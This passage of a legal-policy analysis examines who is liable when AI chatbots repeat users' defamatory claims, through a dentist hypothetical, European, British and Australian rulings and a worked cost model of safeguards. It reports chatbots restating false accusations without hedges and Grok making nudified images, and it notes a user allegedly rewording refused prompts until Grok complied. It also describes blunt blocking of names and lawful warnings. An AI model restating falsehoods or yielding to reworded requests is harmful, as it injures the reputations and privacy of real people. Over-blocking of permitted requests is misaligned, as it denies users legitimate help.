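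A Munich copyright ruling, *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025, published in Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern), considers the user's role more directly. The court held that the operator of a language model controls its output. It accepted that control can pass to a user who provokes a particular output, but said simple prompts are not enough. OpenAI's appeal is pending. Ana supplied the accusation herself, which is more than a simple prompt. That would help the company with outputs A and B, but not with output E, where Ben only asked a question.

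### The European hosting exemption

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects a hosting service from liability for information "stored at the request of a recipient of the service", such as a user's post. The service loses this protection if it knows that the information is illegal and does not promptly remove it. A court may still order a protected service to stop an infringement.

A website that stores Ana's review clearly qualifies. It would still qualify if a chatbot had polished the review, because Ana posted the text and asked the website to store it.

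A chatbot that rewrites the review for Ben has a weaker claim to the exemption. Ana provided the original, but she did not provide the new text or ask anyone to store it, and Ben provided only a question. The Act's introductory notes also say that the exemption does not cover information that comes from the service itself. The Munich court refused to apply Article 6 to Google's Overview because Google had done more than host other people's information.

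An exact quotation is harder to classify. The company could argue that it is displaying information Ana provided, as a website does. Dr. Reed could answer that Article 6 covers only the stored review, not the new answer that the model generated and the company delivered to Ben. No ruling discussed here settles this.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) is considering a related question in a copyright case, *Like Company v Google*. According to IE-Forum, a national court has asked whether a chatbot's provider reproduces a press article when the chatbot displays part of it in response to a user's instruction. An Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, concluded that chatbots that reuse press articles in real time may infringe publishers' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The answer could show how much weight the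 CJEU gives to the user's instruction, but it would not decide who is liable for defamation.

### What *Russmedia* changed

The CJEU limited the hosting exemption in *Russmedia* in December 2025. An unknown person had used a Romanian online marketplace to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies remained on other websites.

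A hosting service that promptly removes unlawful content is normally exempt from liability, but the CJEU held that this exemption does not excuse breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The CJEU's *Data protection* (2025), a press release on the ruling, says that a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before it publishes them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent.

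WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU rules on online marketplaces liability for user content under the GDPR* (2025) calls the ruling a departure from long-standing case law on hosting. MediaLaws' *Online platforms liability and the processing of sensitive data* reads it more narrowly, as requiring targeted safeguards but no general duty to monitor users. The case concerned the older E-Commerce Directive, but Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) points out that Article 6 of the Digital Services Act now contains the same exemption.

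*Russmedia* makes authorship less important, because duties under data protection law depend on who decides why and how to use personal data. A company can therefore have duties under the GDPR even if somebody else wrote every word. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so the Munich publishers could not rely on it, but Dr. Reed could. For example, Dr. Reed might challenge even an exact quotation of Ana's review under the GDPR's requirement that companies keep personal data accurate.

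The duty to check before publication would probably not help Dr. Reed, because it covers sensitive data, such as information about a person's health or sex life, and a claim about a dentist's needles does not fit those categories. The duty is more relevant to sexualised images of real people. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) describes *Russmedia* itself as a case about the non-consensual use of someone's image.

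### Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties on online services, which the regulator Ofcom enforces. The Act's definition of user-generated content includes content that a user makes with an automated tool, if other users of the service can encounter it. If Ana posts output B on a review website, it is her content under the Act even though a chatbot wrote the sentence. The Act does not decide who is liable for defamation.

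An automated account can count as a user unless the service's own provider controls it, so Grok's account on X does not seem to qualify. An image that Grok publishes at a user's request is hard to classify because the user applied an automated tool, but the tool belongs to the provider.

Output A falls outside the definition because only Ana can see it. In February 2026, the British government announced that it would change the law to make all chatbot providers meet the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties concern criminal offences, such as sharing intimate images without consent. Defamation is not a crime in England, so the duties would not cover Ana's rumour.

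Dr. Reed would have to bring an ordinary defamation claim, and the repetition rule would apply. The Defamation Act 2013 gives website operators a defence if they did not post the statement themselves. That defence fits a website hosting Ana's review better than a company whose own chatbot repeats the review to Ben.

Jess Asato, a member of parliament, has sued xAI in the High Court in London. Her claim resembles the American suits over Grok's images, but xAI cannot rely on Section 230 in an English court. If xAI blames the users who wrote the prompts, the court will have to decide under English law whether their role excuses xAI, whose system made and published the pictures.

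### Australia

Two decisions of the High Court of Australia show how much a company has to do before it counts as a publisher. In *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), a former youth detainee sued over comments the public had left on media companies' Facebook pages. The High Court held that the companies had published the comments, whether or not they knew about them, because they had encouraged and helped people to comment by creating the pages and posting stories there. The ruling dealt only with publication, so the companies could still raise defences.

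In *Google v Defteros* (2022), a Melbourne lawyer sued Google over a search result that linked to an old newspaper article about criminal charges against him, which prosecutors later dropped. Australia's High Court held that Google had not published the article by linking to it. Google had helped people find the article, but the newspaper had written it, and each searcher decided whether to open it.

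Output E is closer to *Voller* than to *Defteros*. The chatbot's answer contains the accusation, so Ben learns of it without following a link. The company also plays a larger part than the owner of a Facebook page, since its system selects Ana's review and generates the sentence that Ben reads. *Defteros* would help the company if its chatbot had given Ben only a link and a neutral title.

Since July 2024, some Australian states have given online intermediaries a defence if they provide a way to complain and take reasonable steps within seven days of a complaint. The defence does not cover the author or originator of a statement. To use it, an AI company would therefore have to show that its system's paraphrase was still the user's statement.

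### Which facts decide the cases

| Ruling | What mattered most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BGH on autocomplete | Google's program created the connection, and liability required notice | Google's own content, but no duty to check before notice |
| LG Hamburg on Grok | The statement appeared on an account that xAI ran | xAI responsible |
| LG München I on Overviews | The system wrote new text and made new claims | Google directly responsible |
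| LG Berlin II on perfume brands | Users saw search results, and the company did not steer them | No trademark use by the search company |
| *Russmedia* | The marketplace was responsible for using personal data | No hosting exemption from the GDPR |
| *Voller* | The companies encouraged the comments | Media companies were publishers |
| *Defteros* | Google only linked to the article | Google was not a publisher |

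If attribution depends on who wrote the words, the company has its strongest case when it quotes Ana exactly, and Dr. Reed has hers when the system adds a claim or, in Munich, merely changes the wording. Attribution based on who appears to be speaking can lead to the opposite result. If a chatbot copied Ana's sentence exactly but left out her name and the quotation marks, Ben would have no reason to think that anyone except the company's system was making the claim.

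Control is less decisive because each side can describe it differently. The Munich court looked at who ran the AI, while the Berlin court looked at who had published the underlying information. In output E, a court has to choose whether the company's control of the system or Ana's control of the accusation matters.

Of these facts, Dr. Reed can change only whether the company has been notified. Under the autocomplete ruling, once the company received a letter from Dr. Reed, it would have to check the accusation and stop repeating it if it was false. The letter would not change who wrote the review or how the answer looks to Ben.

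## What does each attribution rule encourage developers to build?

An attribution rule encourages a company to add a safeguard if the safeguard costs less than the damages the company would otherwise pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, under which liability should fall on whoever can reduce harm most cheaply. If several parties can reduce it, any who face no liability will tend to spend too little on prevention. The developer, the deployer and Ana can each do something to protect Dr. Reed, so a rule that makes only one of them the speaker gives the other two little reason to act.

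Most proposals resemble one of four rules:

- **The user alone is the speaker.** The company never pays damages for an echo.
- **The company is always a publisher.** It pays for all the harm its output does, however careful it was. This is stricter than American defamation law, which requires fault.
- **The company is liable after notice.** It pays only for harm to people who complain.
- **The company is liable for unreasonable design.** It pays only if it left out a safeguard that a reasonable company would have used. This is a form of negligence.

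### A worked example

Suppose one company trains and runs a chatbot that repeats customer reviews. All figures here are invented. Without safeguards, false accusations in the chatbot's answers do $1 million of harm to people like Dr. Reed.

Safeguard 1 compares each summary with the original review and restores any missing hedge or source. It costs 300 and removes 60% of the harm, leaving 400. Safeguard 2 stops the chatbot from repeating any criticism of a named person. It costs 500 and removes 90% of the harm, leaving 100, but it also blocks lawful uses worth 400, such as accurate warnings about bad dentists. The company loses 50 of that 400 in business, and its users lose the rest.

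The total cost to society is the cost of the safeguard, plus the remaining harm, plus the value of the lawful uses it blocks. That comes to 1,000 with no safeguards, 700 with safeguard 1 (300 + 400) and 1,000 with safeguard 2 (500 + 100 + 400).

The company considers only its own costs. Under the notice rule, suppose one fifth of the victims complain and the company pays for their share of the harm. Under the negligence rule, suppose courts accept safeguard 1 as reasonable care.

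| Rule | No safeguards | Safeguard 1 | Safeguard 2 | The company's cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 0 | 300 | 550 | No safeguards |
| Always a publisher | 1,000 | 700 | 650 | Safeguard 2 |
| Liable after notice | 200 | 380 | 570 | No safeguards |
| Negligence | 1,000 | 300 | 550 | Safeguard 1 |
| *Total cost to society* | *1,000* | *700* | *1,000* | |

Only the negligence rule leads the company to the option that costs society least. If the user alone is the speaker, the company has no financial reason to add safeguards, because they cost money and save it nothing. The same is true under the notice rule, because paying the few victims who complain is cheaper than preventing the harm. Under the publisher rule, safeguard 2 saves the company 50 compared with safeguard 1, but its users lose 350, which the company has no reason to count.

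Safeguard 1 leaves 400 of harm. Under the negligence rule, the victims get no compensation for it because the company was careful, a drawback that the totals don't show. Under the publisher rule, the company would pay them.

Negligence also depends on how courts define reasonable care. Some scholars consider a company negligent when P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is its size and B is what the company saves by not preventing it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that this formula is debated. Safeguard 1 prevents 600 of harm for 300, so leaving it out is negligent. Moving from safeguard 1 to safeguard 2 prevents another 300 of harm but costs 200 more to build and blocks uses worth 400, so a reasonable company would not do it.

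A court that counted only the company's own costs would instead require safeguard 2, because it costs the company 250 more than safeguard 1 and prevents 300 more harm. To get the right result, the court has to consider people outside the lawsuit, such as a patient who would have read an accurate warning.

### Changing the assumptions

**More complaints.** If a share p of victims complain, the notice rule costs the company 1,000p with no safeguards, 300 + 400p with safeguard 1 and 550 + 100p with safeguard 2. Safeguard 1 is cheapest when p is between one half and five sixths. The same calculation applies to the publisher rule if some victims never sue. If two thirds sue, the costs are about 667, 567 and 617, so the company chooses safeguard 1. A low complaint rate seems more realistic for echoes, though, because Dr. Reed cannot see what a chatbot tells Ben in private.

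The table also leaves out a cheaper response to the notice rule. Suppose the company spends 50 on handling complaints and prevents half the harm to victims who complain. Its own cost falls from 200 to 150, but society's total cost falls only from 1,000 to 950. A notice rule therefore mainly encourages companies to build complaint systems, such as the notice-and-blocking procedure that Volokh proposed.

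The example favours negligence because safeguard 2 blocks so much lawful use. If it blocked uses worth less than 100, safeguard 2 would be best for society, and the publisher rule would lead companies to adopt it. Negligence would not, because a company that met the standard with safeguard 1 would have no reason to go further. The publisher rule would also lead to safeguard 1 if the company itself lost more than 100 of the 400, perhaps because customers cancelled their subscriptions. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan compares negligence with strict liability and calls benefits that go to others rather than the company "externalized benefits".

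Suppose courts wrongly excuse a quarter of careless companies and wrongly blame a quarter of careful ones. The company's expected costs under negligence become 750 with no safeguards, 400 with safeguard 1 and 575 with safeguard 2. Safeguard 1 remains the cheapest option until courts are wrong half the time.

Consistent mistakes do more damage. If courts always accepted a general disclaimer as reasonable care, the company would add the disclaimer and stop there. Henderson and colleagues warn that developers might spend their effort on standard warnings instead of accuracy, then argue that nobody could reasonably have relied on the output.

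**Users who cannot pay.** In theory, making Ana solely liable could still produce safeguard 1, because users who faced 1,000 of liability would pay an extra 300 for a chatbot that reduced it by 600. But they would have to know about the risk, be able to compare products and have enough money for the threat of a lawsuit to matter. If the user has no savings, Dr. Reed also gets no compensation.

The problem remains if a jury divides the fault between Ana and the company. Under proportionate liability, each pays only their own share. A careless company would pay its share of the 1,000, so safeguard 1 is worth paying 300 for only if the jury would assign the company more than 30% of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any defendant who is at fault, so the company could not save money by blaming a user who has no money.

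Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people divide this kind of fault. They gave each of 199 American participants two of four invented cases. In one, an AI system leaked a confidential manuscript. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system, then divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot be legally at fault.

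At first, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the checks (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system. When they could no longer do so, they gave some of the system's share to the user or the victim in 71 of 97 judgments, instead of giving all of it to the deployer. Part of this shift was rescaling, because the remaining percentages had to add up to 100. But in 26 of 95 judgments, the user or victim received more than rescaling would explain.

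In the manuscript case, one participant first assigned 40% to the deployer and 15% to the AI system. In the second round, the deployer's share fell to 30%, while the user's rose from 35% to 45% and the victim's from 10% to 25%. At 30%, the company in the worked example would save nothing by adding safeguard 1.

Nguyen and colleagues also told participants how their percentages would affect what each party paid, and few changed their findings enough to cross a legal threshold. The researchers suggest joint and several liability for people and companies that use or deploy generative AI without reasonable care. That would fit the negligence rule well, since a careful company would still pay nothing. But the participants read short descriptions in an online survey, and none of the cases involved defamation, so the experiment does not show how a jury would divide the blame for Ana's review.

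### When the developer and deployer are separate

A deployer that pays for accidents may be able to pay the developer for a safer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one developer supplies a model to several competing firms. The developer chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms can add training of their own. In simplified form, a firm's cost for each unit it produces is:

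c = a + b / N^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for unsafe output, N is the effective amount of safety training data, and β describes how quickly training reduces accidents.

In the main version of the model, only the firms pay for accidents. The developer still invests in safety because the firms will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because the fees do not cover the full value of its work to the firms. Competition, by contrast, leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

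Higher fines increase b and therefore safety training. When the firms do the extra training themselves, their target for N is proportional to b^(1/(1+β)). If β is 1, the penalty has to quadruple to double the training. Tsoy also finds that fines reduce profits and might slow AI adoption. The results are similar in a version of the model where the developer is liable, since the parties can adjust the fees.

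These results are theoretical. The model assumes that safety training never makes a system less useful, so it cannot represent a safeguard that blocks accurate warnings. Fees cannot protect Dr. Reed, who buys nothing from either company, unless a court makes one of them pay for the harm.

### The penalty for correcting a user

If rewording a claim makes the company its speaker, developers have a reason to build systems that quote users exactly rather than correct them. Suppose Ana's review says that the dental board suspended Dr. Reed for a year, when the board only sent a letter about late paperwork. A system could check the board's records and tell Ben about the letter. But if the company is immune for quoting Ana and liable for anything its system rewords, repeating her false claim is legally safer.

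Suppose false reviews do $1,000 of harm when the chatbot quotes them, but only $100 when it checks and rewrites them. The company pays nothing if the chatbot quotes the reviews, but pays $100 in damages plus the cost of checking if it rewrites them. It therefore has a financial reason to keep the quoting version, even though that version does ten times as much harm.

Henderson and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a company may keep its Section 230 immunity if it ignores bad content, but may lose it if it tries to improve the output. They thought this might push designers towards systems that only quote, which would lose the benefits of generated text. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove a similar penalty that *Stratton Oakmont* had placed on moderation.

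Training raises the same problem. Companies often pay contractors to write good example answers, which makes the model's output look more like the company's own speech. A company that trains on ratings from ordinary users is more likely to keep its protection, but users can manipulate those ratings. A rival dentist could get people to give high ratings to answers that repeat the rumour about Dr. Reed.

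Quoting more can reduce one legal risk but increase the risk of copyright liability. Henderson and colleagues point out that relying heavily on particular sources weakens a company's fair use defence, and Section 230 does not cover copyright claims.

The legal risk of correcting users depends on the test a court applies. Under the American material contribution test, a company should keep its immunity when its correction is accurate, because the correction adds nothing unlawful. The risk comes from inaccurate corrections. The Munich court's reasoning discourages corrections more strongly, because the court treated reworded customer complaints as Google's own statements. Even under the American test, a company that quotes Ana can show a judge two identical sentences, while one that corrects her may have to argue about meaning and accuracy.

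Henderson and colleagues would reduce the penalty through section 230(c)(2), which protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith. They argue that trying to remove false speech should not make a company liable if it would not otherwise be. This argument works well when the system only deletes the mention of the suspension from Ana's review. It is less clear that courts would extend the protection to a new sentence about the board's letter, because the system would be adding content as well as removing it.

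Nobody appears to have shown that companies have switched from paraphrasing to quoting for legal reasons. Google's AI Overviews and most chatbots still paraphrase, which suggests that the commercial benefits have outweighed the legal risk so far.

### Safeguards that suit echoes

Exact quotation protects Dr. Reed in one way, because it keeps the words "I heard". If the answer also names its source, Ben can see that he is reading one reviewer's claim. Other designs can provide these benefits without requiring the system to repeat whatever a user wrote.

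Henderson and colleagues describe systems that compare a summary with its source to make sure the summary adds nothing. A system that repeats what a user said also has to check for omissions, since deleting a hedge like "I heard" adds no words. Repeated checks can make answers slower and more expensive, and they may fail if another instruction in the prompt conflicts with them.

Preserving Ana's uncertainty is easier than asking the model to estimate its own, because the system only has to keep two words from the original review and doesn't need good judgment about Dr. Reed. Research that Henderson and colleagues cite found that training on human feedback can make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. In one study, answers that a model had to give with "100% certainty" were among the least accurate.

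The system could label a user's claim as coming from one reviewer who heard it secondhand, and add that the latest inspection report does not mention it. This label would seldom excuse the company under the republication rule. If a court treats every added sentence as the company's speech, the label also creates something new to sue over. Under a negligence rule, the company could cite the label as evidence of care.

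**Separating users.** A company can prevent a claim in Ana's private conversation from appearing in an answer to Ben. This should block few useful answers, because Ana never meant to share the conversation. Public reviews are harder to handle because patients want to read them. The system could still use reviews for waiting times and prices but hold back an accusation of serious misconduct from a single anonymous reviewer. It might instead give Ben a link to the dental board's register. The drawback is that some of the accusations it holds back will be true.

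If the user alone is the speaker, a company will add these designs only if customers want them. A publisher rule encourages it to leave accusations out altogether, because even a carefully labelled falsehood can lead to damages. A notice rule gives the company a reason to remove a claim after a complaint, but little reason to preserve hedges before then. Negligence can reward all three designs, but only if someone tells the court they were available and affordable.

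### Proposals based on design and negligence

Henderson and colleagues propose a standard close to the negligence rule in the worked example. A company would be liable for false speech only if it had not designed its system using standard practices for reducing the risk of such speech. What anyone at the company knew or intended would not matter. A company that followed recognised best practices would have a safe harbour, meaning guaranteed protection from liability.

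Under a safe harbour, companies know in advance what they have to build, but its value depends on which best practices it lists. Requiring systems to preserve hedges would help Dr. Reed, while requiring only a disclaimer would produce the same result as a court that accepts disclaimers as reasonable care. Henderson and colleagues would also include a procedure for persistent errors, with protection against people who use false complaints to get true statements removed.

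In her introduction to *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* series, the law professor Nina Brown proposes using product liability, the law on injuries from defective products, either as a separate claim or as a way to judge fault within a defamation case. This would avoid the search for a state of mind. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, also in The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh calls design-defect law a helpful analogy for negligence claims.

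Under Brown's approach, a chatbot's design could be defective if it made defamatory output likely. Margot Kaminski's 2024 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, lists Brown's examples, which include training on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accuracy, and failing to test the system or to reduce invented claims.

This approach suits changes that a system makes repeatedly. Suppose Dr. Reed's expert tests the company's summariser on 1,000 reviews and finds that it drops the hedge from 400 of them, while an affordable alternative drops it from 20. Dr. Reed could use those results without having to show that anyone at the company knew about the needle rumour. The approach is much less useful against an exact quotation, because the system did what its designers intended and the falsehood came from Ana.

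American courts may not accept that words can be a defective product. The Free Speech Center at MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* describes *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because the threat of liability could discourage people from sharing ideas. Brown could argue that a chatbot differs from a book because her claim concerns how the system produces errors. But Dr. Reed's injury, like the injuries in *Winter*, would come from what the words mean.

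Kaminski raises another constitutional problem, based on *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). The Supreme Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind in that threats case because it feared that an objective test would deter lawful speech. Kaminski is unsure whether product liability for defamation would survive that reasoning but thinks there is room for it. This problem matters less for Dr. Reed, who can already rely on negligence, than for public figures.

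Nguyen and colleagues note that the EU will apply strict product liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. The new rules cover personal injury, property damage and lost data, so they do not appear to cover damage to reputation alone.

Jane Bambauer, another law professor, focuses on whether an AI company owes anyone a duty of care. Her essay *Negligent AI Speech* (2023) mainly concerns physical harm, such as a reader following dangerous advice. If a court finds no duty, the case ends early even if the plaintiff could prove carelessness. The company then has the same incentives as in the user-alone row of the table.

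Bambauer recommends that courts start by treating AI output like search results or mass media, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech*. Specialised systems that act more like doctors or lawyers might face stricter duties. She also considers comparing a developer to a parent who fails to supervise an adventurous child, which could lead courts to examine how the company finds and fixes recurring problems. In her introduction, part of The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* series, she concludes that existing duty rules could be too broad, too narrow or both.

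Her categories could help a court decide how much care to expect of a company, though they do not transfer directly to defamation, where publishers already have duties towards the people they write about. A company that sells a tool for vetting dentists should probably take more care over accusations of misconduct than one whose general chatbot helps Ana edit a review.

Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, suggested that the court in *Walters* consider the company's conduct before and after release separately. Product liability principles would help the court judge design decisions made before release, while agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, would help it judge the company's oversight afterwards. Dr. Reed could then argue that the company should have tested for missing hedges before release, or that it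 ignored later complaints about them.

In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) propose giving companies distributor status if they warn users about false output and keep search records for a limited time. Their proposal concerns invented claims, but the records could be even more useful for echoes, because they could show whether Ana or the system removed "I heard" and how many people received the answer. Without a requirement to keep records, a company might decide that keeping fewer is safer.

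A similar problem can arise with testing. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a developer should answer for risks identified in its own logs or internal assessments. That rule makes it harder to ignore a known defect, but it could also discourage companies from looking for defects. Under Brown's approach, failing to test can be a defect, which reduces this danger.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect companies from liability for misuse if they take part in a private regulatory scheme. *Operational Agency* would limit a developer's liability when a user deliberately defeats strong safeguards. Neither proposal fits ordinary requests like Ana's and Ben's very well.

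### How developers have responded so far

Evidence about how developers respond to liability is limited, and some of it comes from companies in the middle of lawsuits. The clearest example is xAI's response to Minnesota's nudification law. According to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), xAI says it disabled nudification for users in the state, added location-based restrictions, and moderated over 10% more image-editing prompts from Minnesota.

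The law very likely caused these changes, because xAI made them for one state around the time that state's law took effect. xAI's own rules already prohibited nudifying real people, so the threat of penalties seems to have achieved something the rules had not. The law imposes a duty on the toolmaker regardless of who counts as the speaker, so it is most similar to the publisher rule.

The Minnesota figures do not show how many of the additional blocked requests were harmless. xAI had a reason to emphasise the burden because it was asking a court to block the law. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports xAI's calculation that 100,000 unlawful images could lead to $50 billion in penalties. The risk of such large penalties gives a company a strong reason to block doubtful requests, as with safeguard 2 in the worked example.

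OpenAI seems to have used a similarly blunt safeguard for text. The brief by Musser and colleagues cites a December 2024 report by the technology site Ars Technica that certain names made ChatGPT stop responding. Blocking a name takes little effort and prevents many false statements about that person. Blocking Dr. Reed's name would stop the chatbot from repeating the rumour, but it would block even more legitimate requests than a filter for one accusation.

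Disclaimers are much more common. They helped OpenAI win *Walters*, but so did its work to reduce errors, as Quinn Emanuel points out. The ruling therefore gives companies a reason to do both. It does not show that a disclaimer alone would have been enough, or that disclaimers make readers less likely to believe a false accusation.

xAI has also tried to pass costs to a user by suing Terry Harwood. The Next Web reports its allegation that Grok refused Harwood's requests and that he kept rewording them until it complied. If this is true, it supports xAI's argument that he was responsible. It also shows that someone could defeat the safeguard by trying again. Recovering money from users like Harwood would reduce xAI's reason to fix that weakness.

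Other possible responses are still predictions. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) suggests that the cost of defending these claims could prevent AI companies from getting liability insurance. In Reason, Elizabeth Nolan Brown expects some companies, especially smaller ones, to decide that the legal risk is too great if Section 230 never protects AI output. A small company might instead buy a model from a larger developer that can afford the safeguards. This would reduce competition but could still leave Ana with a chatbot that helps her write reviews.
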